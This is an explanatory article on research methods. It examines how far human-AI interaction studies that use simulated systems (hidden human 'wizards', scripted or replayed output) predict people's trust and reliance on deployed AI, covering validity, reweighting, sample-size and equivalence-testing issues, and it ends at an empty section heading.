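# How far user studies with simulated AI predict behaviour with deployed systems

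## What simulated AI studies are and why researchers run them

A simulated AI study is an experiment on how people use AI in which a stand-in replaces a working system. The stand-in may be a hidden person who types the replies or a set of answers the researchers prepared beforehand. Researchers have run such studies since the 1960s, at first because the machines they wanted to study did not exist. They still run them now that many of those machines exist, so a good part of the evidence on how people trust, follow or resist AI comes from experiments with simulated systems.

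*How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023) is a typical example. The researchers recruited people who already knew statistics and programming, and had them analyse data in JupyterLab, a notebook program for writing and running code. An assistant inside the notebook suggested how to plan the analysis and how to carry it out. To make the task feel important, the researchers told participants that their results would affect whether a soccer league put money into bias training. One of the researchers secretly played the assistant from a separate room, joining the video call under a pseudonym, watching the participant's screen and sending suggestions from a list prepared before the session. The participants' reactions were real, but they were responding to a person using a prepared list, so the study doesn't show whether they would treat a language model's own suggestions the same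 way.

### Where the output comes from

These experiments differ in how much the researcher controls what the participant sees and how much the output depends on what the participant does.

| Source of output | What the participant receives | Researcher's control | Dependence on the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden person (the "wizard") | Replies that someone chooses or types during the session | Partial; a protocol narrows the wizard's choices | High |
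| Scripted output | Answers the researchers wrote in advance, planned errors included | Nearly complete | None, or a few fixed branches |
| Replayed output | Genuine model output from an earlier run, often a selection | Over which outputs appear, not over their wording | None |
| Live model | Output that a working model generates during the session | Low; settings and instructions only | High in conversation |

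Studies often mix these. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of how passers-by respond to a robot that gets stuck in the street, two researchers shared the wizard's job. One used a gamepad to drive the robot and wave its flag, and could improvise in response to what people did. The other listened to the passers-by over a video call and answered on the robot's screen with one of several fixed phrases.

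A study in which a hidden person simulates the AI is usually called a Wizard-of-Oz study, though usage varies. Vivian Lai and colleagues, who surveyed experiments on decisions made with AI help in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), applied the term to any study in which researchers made up the model's output, whether or not a hidden person was involved. The narrower meaning is more useful because a hidden person, unlike a script, can answer questions nobody foresaw.

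### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the system's advice, and researchers measure it by recording decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue for distinguishing the two. People may give a system a high trust rating only because it agrees with them, and they may depend on a system they hardly trust because they have to. Overreliance is following wrong advice, measured as the share of the wrong advice shown that the person followed. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

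Suppose a participant sorts 20 X-ray images into healthy and diseased, with advice from a system that is right on 15 and wrong on 5. Afterwards she rates her trust in it at 6 out of 7. She followed 14 of the 15 correct pieces of advice, which is 93 percent on one of the measures that Campagner and colleagues (2026) set out. She also followed 4 of the 5 wrong ones, so her overreliance is 80 percent. She gets 15 images right, the same score she would have got by always following the advice. A second participant rates his trust at only 3, follows the same 14 correct pieces of advice but only 1 of the wrong ones, and gets 18 right. From the trust ratings alone, the system would have seemed to suit her better.

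The overreliance figure also depends on which cases are counted and what they are divided by. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that takes the cases in which a person started with the right answer and the advice changed it to a wrong one, and divides them by all the cases in which person and system initially disagreed. The first participant accepted 4 wrong answers. If 3 of these replaced right answers of her own, the other matched a mistake she had already made, and she initially disagreed with the system on 10 images, her overreliance by this formula is 3 in 10, or 30 percent, for the same behaviour. Anyone comparing a laboratory figure with one from a deployed system first has to check that both were calculated the same way.

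Persuasion studies measure persuasive effect, which is the change in a stated belief or intention that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group. If agreement with a policy rises by 8 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked to a chatbot, and by 3 points among people who did not, the persuasive effect is 5 points. It does not measure whether the chatbot's statements were true or whether participants later behave differently.

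### From closed-circuit television to the Wizard of Oz

Nigel Cross, a British design researcher, ran an early set of simulations for a master's thesis in 1967. Computer-aided design was then mostly proposals, and Cross wanted to find out what architects would ask of it. Cross (2001) recalls in *Can a machine design?* that an architect with a small design brief wrote questions on cards in front of a closed-circuit television camera. In another room, a team of architects and building engineers read the cards and sent answers back to a screen, typically after about 30 seconds. The architects found the ten sessions, each about an hour long, hard work and stressful. They reported that the "computer" helped them work faster, mainly because it settled their doubts quickly, and they took its answers to be reliable.

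They had some reason to, because a room of experts was answering them. For a doctorate finished in 1974, Cross tested real programs on a different task, arranging a building's rooms to reduce walking between them. Designers who used the interactive programs produced worse layouts than either unaided people or fully automatic programs. The tasks differed and the terminals of the time were crude, so this is not a controlled comparison with the 1967 sessions, but it does suggest how easily human stand-ins can outperform the machine they represent.

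The next well-known case was the "listening typewriter", which Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz of IBM presented in 1981. As Green and Wei-Haas (1985) describe it in *The Wizard of Oz*, people dictated into a microphone, a skilled typist in another room typed what they said, and the words appeared one at a time on a screen in front of the speaker. Saying "nuts" erased the last word. No machine of the day could have done this with a large vocabulary. A partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, gave the operator a machine shorthand system instead of an ordinary keyboard. This change matters because participants experience the operator's typing speed as the speed of the machine.

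The name "Wizard of Oz" came from Johns Hopkins University, where J. F. Kelley was developing a calendar program that accepted plain English. In the account Green and Wei-Haas consider most likely, someone at a seminar asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter behind the curtain, and Kelley replied that this was what happened to Dorothy. They say the name first appeared in print in Kelley's 1983 thesis, while Porcheron and colleagues (2020) date it to 1982.

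*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes a study in which the wizard, the experimenter standing in for the program, was meant to be temporary. At first the experimenter produced every reply. Kelley built a first version of the language processor from the sentences that participants typed. Fifteen people then used it while the experimenter stepped in wherever it failed. After each session Kelley extended the program to cover what it had missed, and the interventions became rare. Finally, six more people used the program without the experimenter's help, and it handled between 86 and 97 percent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts.

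Later researchers mostly kept the human operator who simulates the system but dropped the repeated rounds of design. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 24 percent reported using the method iteratively.

### Reasons for simulating

The oldest reason for simulating a machine is that it does not exist yet, and this still holds for many robots. Maure and Bruno (2025) write that many applications of socially assistive robots, which help people by interacting with them, depend on a remote operator because engineers cannot yet build a robot that works competently on its own. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of why people turn down free gifts from robots, used a wizard because the researchers lacked the time and resources to make the robot autonomous.

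This argument has become much weaker for text assistants. Khadpe and colleagues, in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), hired five customer-support workers to play a chatbot because they wanted it to perform well enough for their result to still hold as AI models improved. Researchers can now use a capable language model instead.

A better reason to simulate an AI today is control over its errors. Lai and colleagues list 11 studies that used no actual model, and explain that inventing the output let researchers set the system's accuracy, choose the type of error and try different styles of explanation. A live model would rarely give every participant 5 wrong answers in 20, at the same points and of the same seriousness, but a researcher can write them in an afternoon.

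Simulation also helps researchers keep the AI's answers the same for every participant. If half the participants see an explanation beside each answer and half do not, the researcher wants any difference in reliance to come from the explanation, not from one group getting worse answers. Scripts and replayed output guarantee that both groups get the same answers. A hidden person playing the AI, known as the wizard, has to take care to be consistent. In *Too good to be true*, the wizard practised in a pilot study and then followed the same detailed script for every participant.

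Simulation also lets researchers study overreliance without waiting for a deployed system to fail and harm patients, because a doctor who follows bad advice about an invented patient injures nobody. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes similar exercises for the workplace, in which an organisation tests whether its staff can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, and uses medicine as its worked example. Keeping studies safe in this way usually involves misleading the participants.

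Each of these advantages comes from leaving something out. *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023), an anonymous workshop paper broadly supportive of the method, lists as a benefit that a wizard removes the delays and faults of speech recognition, which could otherwise confuse the results. Users of the finished product will still face those delays and faults. Researchers can also script only the mistakes they think of. The same paper points to the many ways ChatGPT might fail, and expresses doubt that a wizard could mimic a system whose behaviour is hard to predict before it is trained. Lai and colleagues also warn that unrealistic simulations can make a study less valid and limit how far its results generalise.

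### How common the practice is

In the most recent count, Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that measured, from people's actual decisions, whether participants relied on AI advice when they should and did not when they should not. They found 22, of which 15 used an actual model and 7, just under a third, used a simulated one. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. At least 13 of the 15 experiments with an actual model therefore tested it on people without expertise in the task or the system. In a companion review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decisions. Because the 22 experiments were chosen for one kind of measurement, they cannot show how often the whole field uses simulated AI, but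 they bear most directly on overreliance.

The 15 actual models include regression models, support-vector machines and other classifiers, which assign a fixed item, such as a hotel review or a loan application, to a category. A trained classifier gives an item the same label whether it runs during the session or a week earlier, so participants see the same output from a live model as from a replayed one. Conversation is different because each reply depends on what the user has just typed. Raees and Papangelis note that measures of reliance on generative AI, whose answers often have no single correct version, remain little explored.

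Robotics researchers still regularly use a hidden human operator, or wizard. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) examined 14 recent papers on wizard-operated systems, most of them built to control physical robots. Riek's older review does not report what share of all robot studies used a wizard, but it does describe how they used one. The wizard handled speech or language in 72 percent of the experiments. About 91 percent limited what the wizard could make the robot say or do, but only 11 percent limited what the wizard could recognise. Many of these robots therefore combined a limited set of words and actions with a human's understanding. Riek found that only 3.7 percent of the experiments reported measuring the wizard's errors.

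How closely a simulated AI has to resemble the deployed system depends on what researchers want to claim about that system. Suppose that a few hundred people sort the X-ray images with scripted advice and, on average, accept four of the five planted errors. The researchers might conclude that people sometimes accept wrong advice from an AI, which is a claim that an effect exists. If half of the participants also saw explanations and accepted more of the errors than the others did, the researchers might conclude that explanations increase overreliance, which is a claim about direction. They might also conclude that people accept 80 percent of an AI's mistakes, which is a claim about size, but that figure depends largely on which five errors they wrote.

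## When a finding about one system should hold for another

Whether that 80 percent would also hold for an X-ray assistant in a hospital is a question of external validity. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023), following a textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), defines external validity as how far a causal relationship holds when the experimental units, settings, treatments or measurements change. In the paper's example, a drug that lowers blood pressure in Germany may not do so in Mexico, where people eat, live and work differently. No experiment is valid for every setting, so the question makes sense only for a named target, such as the radiologists of one hospital using one assistant next year.

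### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

An experiment can differ from its target in its people, treatment, outcome or context, and the X-ray study differs from a hospital in all four. Its participants are crowd workers rather than radiologists, and the advice they see is scripted rather than generated by a live model. They click "healthy" or "diseased", whereas a radiologist enters a diagnosis in a patient's record. They also work in a browser window at home, not on a ward where a colleague may be waiting for the answer.

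Political methodologists have written formal assumptions for generalising across people, settings, treatments and outcomes, and some are easier to defend than others. Differences between people are the easiest to correct after the study. If the study included some radiologists as well as novices, the researchers can give the radiologists' results more weight until the sample resembles the hospital's staff. For this to work, they must have measured every characteristic that affects both who took part and how strongly people respond. Weighting can't help with anything that was the same for all participants. If nobody in the study had a deadline, the data contain nothing about how deadlines change reliance, and the researchers need an argument from outside the study. Researchers can do even less about differences in treatments and outcomes afterwards, so the usual advice is to make both resemble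 the target before the experiment starts.

The deployed system may also change. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings lose value when the thing under study changes quickly, and treats "temporal validity" as a form of external validity. Munger was writing about the internet and politics, but the point applies at least as well to language models, because a company can replace the model behind an assistant between an experiment and its publication.

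Differences between systems matter less for a conclusion about the direction of an effect than for one about its size, because the size can change a lot without the direction reversing. The direction is enough for a psychologist testing a theory, but a hospital deciding whether an assistant is worth its cost needs to know the size. In experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, effects had the same direction in fixed text and live conversation but differed in size.

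Researchers can also support a claim about the sign of an effect without reproducing the deployed system. They test several versions of the treatment, chosen so that the deployed version's effect probably lies between the smallest and largest effects they measure. If every version has a positive effect, and the deployed version's effect does lie in that range, then it is positive too. For example, an experimenter might write one script with crude errors and another with errors that would fool a specialist, and expect a live model's errors to be more convincing than the first and less convincing than the second. If the live model's errors are more convincing than those in either script, the argument no longer works.

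A claim that an effect exists needs the least evidence. A study that uses one script of simulated AI advice is enough to support it, and researchers then only need to check whether the deployed system ever gives that kind of advice.

### One label, several treatments

Suppose researchers recruit radiologists from the target hospital, run the study on the ward and record real diagnoses. If the AI advice still comes from a script, they learn how radiologists respond to that script. Simulated AI is therefore mainly a problem of treatment, because the advice tested in the experiment differs from the advice the conclusion is about.

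Medical statisticians have long dealt with labels that cover several treatments. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which includes mothers who stop early and mothers who continue for months, some of whom supplement the milk or use a bottle. The effect of starting therefore depends on what the mothers in the study did next, and the paper warns that this affects transfer to new settings in ways that may be hard to predict. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes ignoring such differences as "comparing different treatments under the same label". "AI advice" is a looser label than "starting breastfeeding", because it covers systems that differ in accuracy, tone, speed, length of answer and whether the user can ask a follow-up question.

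*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives an exact condition, though for experiments on models and not on people. A proxy treatment a′ can stand in for a target treatment a only if

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ)

where τ is the causal effect, y is the outcome and ψ is the surrounding set-up. Nothing in the equation requires the two treatments to look alike. A crude script might happen to produce the same overreliance as a live model. A script copied word for word from a live model might not, because a real user would have asked one more question and exposed the mistake. The paper classes this condition under construct validity, which concerns whether the causal question itself stays the same, and admits that the line between construct and external validity can be blurry. Under either name, a realistic appearance is weak evidence that a stand-in is adequate. The direct evidence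 is a comparison of effects.

### Reweighting by type of output

There is one case in which researchers can calculate the effect of a deployed system from an experiment with a stand-in. It arises when both produce the same types of output in different proportions. The effect in deployment is then a weighted sum:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e₁ is the effect of the first type of output on people, and w₁ is that type's share of the deployed system's output. The effects come from the experiment's measurements, and the shares come from records of the deployed system.

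de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, make a closely related point about conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented profiles with randomly assigned features. One example that de la Cuesta and colleagues use is the effect of a political candidate's being female, which is an average over the parties and policies that the researchers gave the candidates. Most such experiments show every combination equally often. Real candidates don't come in equal proportions, so the average for a real election may be different even if voters react to each candidate exactly as they did in the experiment.

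In this invented example, people follow 20 percent of an AI's obvious errors, such as a diagnosis for the wrong organ, and 60 percent of its plausible ones. A researcher scripts the simulated AI to make four obvious errors for each plausible one. The live model makes four plausible errors for each obvious one, since live models' mistakes often read well.

| Source of advice | Obvious errors (people follow 20%) | Plausible errors (people follow 60%) | Overreliance |
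|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 80% of errors | 20% of errors | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28% |
| Live model | 20% of errors | 80% of errors | 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 52% |

In this example, people respond to obvious errors and to plausible errors just as they did in the scripted study, yet overreliance nearly doubles because the live model produces a different mix of the two. Treating 28 percent as a general fact about people and AI would therefore be badly wrong, but a reader who had the rate for each type of error and the live model's mix could have calculated the right answer. A scripted study is much more useful if it reports overreliance for each type of error instead of one overall figure.

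Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, so the number of mistakes they make also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a scripted AI is wrong in 25 percent of cases and participants accept 28 percent of its wrong advice, they accept wrong advice in 7 percent of all cases. If a live model is wrong in only 5 percent of cases and its users accept 52 percent of its wrong advice, they accept wrong advice in 2.6 percent of all cases. The live model's users make fewer mistakes from wrong advice, despite their higher overreliance.

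The same arithmetic shows when the direction of an effect should carry over from a scripted system to a live one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that explanations make people follow plausible errors 15 points more often but obvious errors 5 points less often, because the explanation makes an obvious error look absurd. With the script's mix of errors, explanations reduce overreliance by 1 point. With the live model's mix, they increase it by 11. Researchers relying on the script would have recommended explanations that increased overreliance in deployment. If explanations had made people follow both types of error more often, no change in the mix could have reversed the direction of the effect. A claim about direction is much stronger when researchers have checked that the effect runs the same way for each type of output.

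### When reweighting fails

The formula requires a measured effect for every type of output, but a script contains only the types its writer thought of. If 30 percent of a live model's errors are of a kind that no participant saw, researchers can only set limits on overreliance in deployment. Suppose people follow 40 percent of the errors that the study covered. Overreliance in deployment is then between 28 percent, if users reject all of the unfamiliar errors, and 58 percent, if they accept them all. This range is too wide for most decisions.

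A more serious difficulty is that people's response to one type of output may depend on how often they meet the others. Participants who see several obvious errors may start checking everything, and so catch plausible errors that they would otherwise have missed. In the invented example, the 60 percent came from a script full of obvious errors. Users of a live model that seldom makes obvious errors might follow 75 percent of the plausible ones, which would put overreliance at 64 percent instead of 52. Error prevalence can have a similar effect, because users may check more when a system is wrong once in four cases than when it is wrong once in a hundred. Where this happens, the effect of each type of output changes with the mix, so researchers cannot apply a figure measured in one mix to another.

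Earlier exchanges cause a similar problem within a single session. The usual statistical model assumes that responses do not carry over from one observation to the next (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*). Conversation breaks this assumption because each question and answer builds on the ones before.

In conversation, users also influence which errors appear. Suppose half of a system's users are novices, who follow 80 percent of plausible errors, and half are experts, who follow 40 percent. If novices ask vague questions that draw out mistakes, and so receive three quarters of the plausible errors, users follow 70 percent of those errors overall. The formula would give 60 percent, the average of the two rates, because it multiplies an average mix of errors by an average response and ignores the link between them. Studies with scripted output can't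 detect this link because every participant gets the same errors. Researchers could account for it by applying the formula separately to novices and experts, but only if they know which errors each group meets in deployment.

### Why a handful of items is not enough

The example treats 20 and 60 percent as known, but a researcher has to estimate them, often from very few errors, such as the five in the X-ray script. If one of the five happens to be unusually convincing, the overall estimate will be too high, and recruiting more people will make it more precise without correcting it.

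Psychologists know this as the problem of stimulus sampling. Herbert Clark raised it in 1973 about language research, where experimenters tested people on a short list of words and then drew conclusions about words in general. Their statistical tests accounted for variation between participants but not between words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the standard tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Clark's warning had little effect outside language research. In 2012, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, still described the problem as pervasive and largely ignored.

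Another invented calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose errors differ in how convincing they are, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and people differ in how readily they follow advice, with a standard deviation of 30. A study shows the same five errors to 1,000 people. Differences between people contribute 30/√1,000, or about 1 point, to the standard error. Differences between errors contribute 20/√5, or about 9 points, and adding participants would not reduce this. Now suppose the researchers write 40 errors and recruit only 100 people, showing each person a different set of five. The total standard error falls from about 9 points to less than 5.

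The same limit applies to statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. Judd and colleagues explain that with a fixed set of items, power often levels off well below 100 percent, although many researchers assume that enough participants will bring it close to that. They plot a case with a medium-sized effect, half a standard deviation, in which each item belongs to only one of the two conditions. If differences between items account for 30 percent of the variation, power levels off at roughly 20 percent with 8 items and 70 percent with 32. Researchers often use a number of items near the lower end of this range. In one field that Judd and colleagues cite, the average study had 80 participants and 12 items.

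The risk is smaller when both groups of participants see the same items. If half the participants see explanations beside the five errors and half see the errors alone, an unusually convincing error raises both groups' figures, so its effect largely cancels out when the groups are compared. Explanations may still work differently on different errors. A comparison between a script and a live model needs a large sample of errors from each, because the two make different errors.

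Judd and colleagues' remedy is to give different participants different items. When 30 people each respond to 15 items, the study uses 15 items in total if they share one set and 450 if each person has a different set. If writing 450 items is impractical, researchers can split the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45. A live model partly achieves this because it generates new output in every session. But an experiment with 1,000 conversations and a single chatbot has still sampled only one system from which to draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

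### What a test of transfer needs

The most direct way to find out whether a result from a study with simulated AI transfers is to repeat the study with a live model. The two versions have to share a task and a population. If crowd workers received scripted advice in an older study and doctors receive live advice in a newer one, any difference in overreliance could be due to the change in participants. A better approach is to recruit one group of people and assign them at random to a script or a live model, with the same instructions, screen and measure of reliance.

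A live model's answers differ in content from a script's, and the model also responds to the user. A third group of participants helps separate the effects of these two differences. Researchers can record each live session and replay the model's answers to another participant, who can't influence them. A difference in behaviour between the script and replay groups then suggests an effect of content, while a difference between the replay and live groups suggests an effect of interaction.

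Failing to find a difference between two systems does not establish that a finding transfers from one to the other. With few participants, almost any comparison will be statistically non-significant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a single psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible, say 10 percentage points of overreliance in either direction. They then test two hypotheses, that overreliance is at least 10 points higher with the live model than with the script, and that it is at least 10 points lower. If the data reject both, the researchers can conclude that the two are equivalent within the margin.

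Two results are equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between them lies wholly inside the equivalence margin. An interval from −3 to 9 points would establish equivalence, while one from −12 to 18 would be inconclusive, though neither result differs significantly from zero. An interval from 2 to 8 points would show a real difference that is too small to matter.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data, since otherwise they can widen it until the result passes. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest starting from consequences, for example by working out the smallest result that would change clinical practice. Drug regulators already have a fixed standard. They count a copy of a drug as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' levels in the body lies between 0.80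 and 1.25. Where neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This is workable, but it makes the margin depend on the budget. With 100 people in each group, the margin is 0.41 standard deviations. If each person meets one wrong answer and about half of them follow it, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points and the margin is 21 points. A study of that size could rule out only differences nearly as large as the 24-point gap between 28 and 52 percent in the invented example, or larger.

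Narrower margins are expensive. For an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when there is truly no difference, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

people, where Δ is the margin in standard deviations. A margin of 10 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, takes 429 people in each group by Lakens's figures. Halving it to 5 points takes 1,713. These numbers allow only for variation between people, so a study with few errors would need more of those too.

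Testing whether an effect transfers takes even more participants than testing whether a rate does. Suppose explanations raise overreliance by 25 points with a script and by 15 with a live model. The main effect, averaged over the two sources, is 20 points, and the difference between the effects is 10, half as large. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, shows that a difference of this relative size takes 16 times as many people to estimate as the main effect. With N people split evenly among the four conditions, the main effect is a difference between two averages of N/2 people each. Its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of individual responses. The difference between the effects combines four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. This difference is half as big as the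 main effect and its standard error is twice as big, which makes the ratio of signal to noise four times lower. Precision grows with the square root of the sample, so making up a factor of four takes 4², or 16, times as many people. If 400 participants are enough to show that explanations raise overreliance, it takes 6,400 to show that they raise it more with a script than with a live model.

A study whose 400 participants give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect, averaged over both systems, has only a 10 percent chance of detecting a difference between the systems half that size. If it does find a significant difference, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large. Raising the chance of detecting the difference to 80 percent would take 16 times as many participants. Larger differences need fewer. If the effect fell from 30 points with the simulated system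 to 10 with the live one, the study would need 4 times as many participants, and if it fell from 40 points to zero, the original 400 would be enough. Researchers can therefore test whether an effect disappears with a live model using a fairly small sample. Testing whether it shrinks by a third or so takes more participants than most laboratories can recruit, and a test sensitive enough to show that it stays the same needs at least as many.

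Psychology studies often have too few participants to show whether two effects differ. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power to detect a typical difference between effects was 18 percent. Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, a shortcut that the methods blog Data Colada criticises. Suppose explanations raise overreliance by 12 points with a scripted AI and by 9 with a live model, and each estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of 11 points. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 3 points with a margin of error of about 16, so it is not significant.

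## Studies in which a person plays the machine

Participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study can hold something close to a real conversation, but the treatment is harder to specify than a script because two participants who say the same thing may get different replies at different speeds. Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, note that researchers know little about how these sessions work in practice. Those details determine how closely the participant's experience resembles a session with a live model, and so affect how well the findings transfer.

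### A session from start to finish

The travel-planning experiment in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* tested whether a chatbot's description changes what people think of it after using it. Khadpe and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and falsely told them they would be talking to a bot. Four groups read that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and a fifth group read no description. Participants rated their expectations of the bot, then used a chat window inside the survey to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, choosing a hotel and two flights.

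One of the five customer-support workers acted as the wizard for each participant. The wizard could see the participant's messages and the researchers' hand-built database of hotels and flights, but not the description the participant had read. Each new participant came from a randomly chosen group, so an unusually quick or helpful wizard would not systematically favour one description.

Wizards had to keep a neutral tone, search the database at every turn and list all the matching hotels in database order. If someone asked about anything else, the wizards said they did not have that information. They had templates for common exchanges and typed the rest themselves. Before the study, they practised on the researchers, who gave feedback to reduce differences between wizards. A reply took as long as the wizard needed to search and type.

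The researchers kept the chat logs, measured the length of each conversation and compared the kinds of words that participants and wizards used in each group. Comparing the wizards' words can reveal whether they treated some groups differently despite not knowing which was which.

After the chat, participants rated the bot again and explained how they thought it worked technically. The researchers used these explanations to check for suspicion, and deliberately did not mention a hidden human in the question. Two coders independently identified the same 13 people who suspected one, usually because of a typing error or a slow reply. One wrote, "I'm like 90% sure it's not a bot". Other participants confidently described the database and training they thought the bot had. The researchers excluded the 13 and analysed the remaining 140. They report a suspicion rate of 10.4 percent, which is 13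 divided by 125, the number of participants they had calculated they needed. Out of the 153 people in these two groups, the rate is 8.5 percent.

Finally, the researchers debriefed everyone, explaining the study's purpose and that the bot had been a person. Debriefing does not satisfy all critics of the method. Nasir, Oppliger and Bruno (2022) note in *Questioning Wizard of Oz* that the method faces the objection that it is deceptive.

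Excluding suspicious participants makes sense when the question is how people treat something they believe to be a machine. But it removes people after the treatment has started to affect them. Someone who expects a machine like a toddler and gets a fluent comparison of Paris hotels has more reason to suspect a human than someone who expects one like a professional. If the toddler group therefore loses more of its sceptics, the groups are no longer comparable, despite random assignment. With 13 exclusions the distortion is probably small, but it could be large in a study that excludes a third of its participants.

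Suspicion is also hard to interpret without a real machine for comparison, because some participants who suspect a hidden operator would have suspected a working system too. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2020), in *An Attentive Listening System with Android ERICA*, had 20 people aged 70 to 90 talk to a humanlike robot twice, once when it ran by itself and once with a hidden operator. Asked on a seven-point scale whether a human was operating the robot, they gave the autonomous version an average of 3.3 and the operated one 2.9. The difference was not significant, and the ratings give no sign that participants could spot the operator.

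The travel study mainly found that modest descriptions of the bot helped. On a five-point scale, participants who expected low competence rated their willingness to keep using the bot at 4.25, against 3.42 for those who expected high competence. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system against what they expected. Usability ratings rose during the chat in both groups, from 2.41 to 4.02 with the modest descriptions and from 3.10 to 3.58 with the impressive ones. On average, the wizards beat expectations in both groups, so the study can't show what happens when a system falls short of them. Today's language models are probably closer to those wizards than the chatbots of 2020 were, so the finding may apply better now than when it was published.

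### How wizards differ from machines

For most of the method's history, researchers worried mainly that wizards understood too much. Wizards know what a participant means even when the words are unclear, and they notice when a conversation has gone wrong. In *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions*, Levin and Passonneau observe that dialogues with wizards rarely contain the misrecognitions and misunderstandings typical of machines. Studies with wizards may therefore miss the moments when users lose patience with a system or stop believing it.

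One way to reduce the advantage is to have the wizard read the output of a speech recogniser, mistakes included, instead of hearing the participant. Levin and Passonneau describe an experiment on giving directions in which wizards often couldn't interpret a reply but rarely misinterpreted one. Wizards did best when they asked something relevant to the task, such as whether the user could see a wooden house, and worked out the location from the answer instead of asking the user to repeat. In another study, on tourist information, researchers varied the share of words that reached the wizard wrongly. Even at the highest error rate, wizards helped users complete their tasks. Wizards who receive a machine's flawed input clearly still use human judgment to decide what to do next.

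Levin and Passonneau therefore propose removing the wizard's abilities one at a time. They planned to test this on a telephone service for a library that lends audio and Braille books. One wizard would receive only the information the automatic system receives, but could respond freely. A second wizard would also have to choose from the system's own list of actions. The automatic system would handle other calls. If the restricted wizard did much better than the system, the system must be choosing badly, because both had the same information and options. If the freer wizard did much better than the restricted one, the list of actions would be too limited. The same design could show which human ability a Wizard-of-Oz result depends on, and so whether a given live system is likely to reproduce it.

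In *The DIM system*, Johnstone, Berry and Nguyen (1993) split the wizard's job between two people to create a realistically degraded channel. They found that this produced a style of interaction very different from that of a human operator.

Even small changes to the wizard's equipment affect how participants rate the system. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira, 2026), 25 people discussed ethical dilemmas with a robotic head for five minutes at a time. Five wizards each controlled the robot in three ways. In the most restricted version, the wizard watched video, read a speech recogniser's transcript, and pressed buttons for prewritten remarks or typed others. The second version added live sound. In the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset that passed the wizard's voice and facial expressions to the robot.

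| Wizard's equipment | Average pause before the robot replied | Perceived intelligence (out of 5) | Overall impression (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and transcript, prewritten remarks | 6.7 seconds | 3.16 | 2.78 |
| The same, with live sound | 2.7 seconds | 3.61 | 3.29 |
| Headset, wizard's own voice | 2.3 seconds | 3.95 | 3.83 |

Comparing the first two rows is more informative, because in both the robot delivered prepared remarks in a synthetic voice, although its face and the particular voice varied between conversations. Letting the wizard hear the participant cut the pause by four seconds and raised perceived intelligence by almost half a point. A paper that reports only that "a wizard controlled the robot" omits a detail that can change its results by that much. The headset replaced the synthetic voice with the wizard's own, and 42 percent of users thought a human might be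 controlling that version. Just over half of them mentioned the voice.

Wizards also differ from one another, and they tire over repeated sessions in a way that a live model doesn't. All five in this study had experience in performing arts and an hour of practice, yet they found the headset the most demanding of the three. One reported feeling overwhelmed by the effort to perform. Another found the transcript version socially easier because it let them withdraw from an awkward conversation. Khadpe and colleagues dealt with differences between wizards by randomising, which prevents those differences from biasing a comparison between groups. But five wizards are still only five examples of how a system might behave, which raises the same difficulty as a script with five errors.

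### Getting wizards to make mistakes

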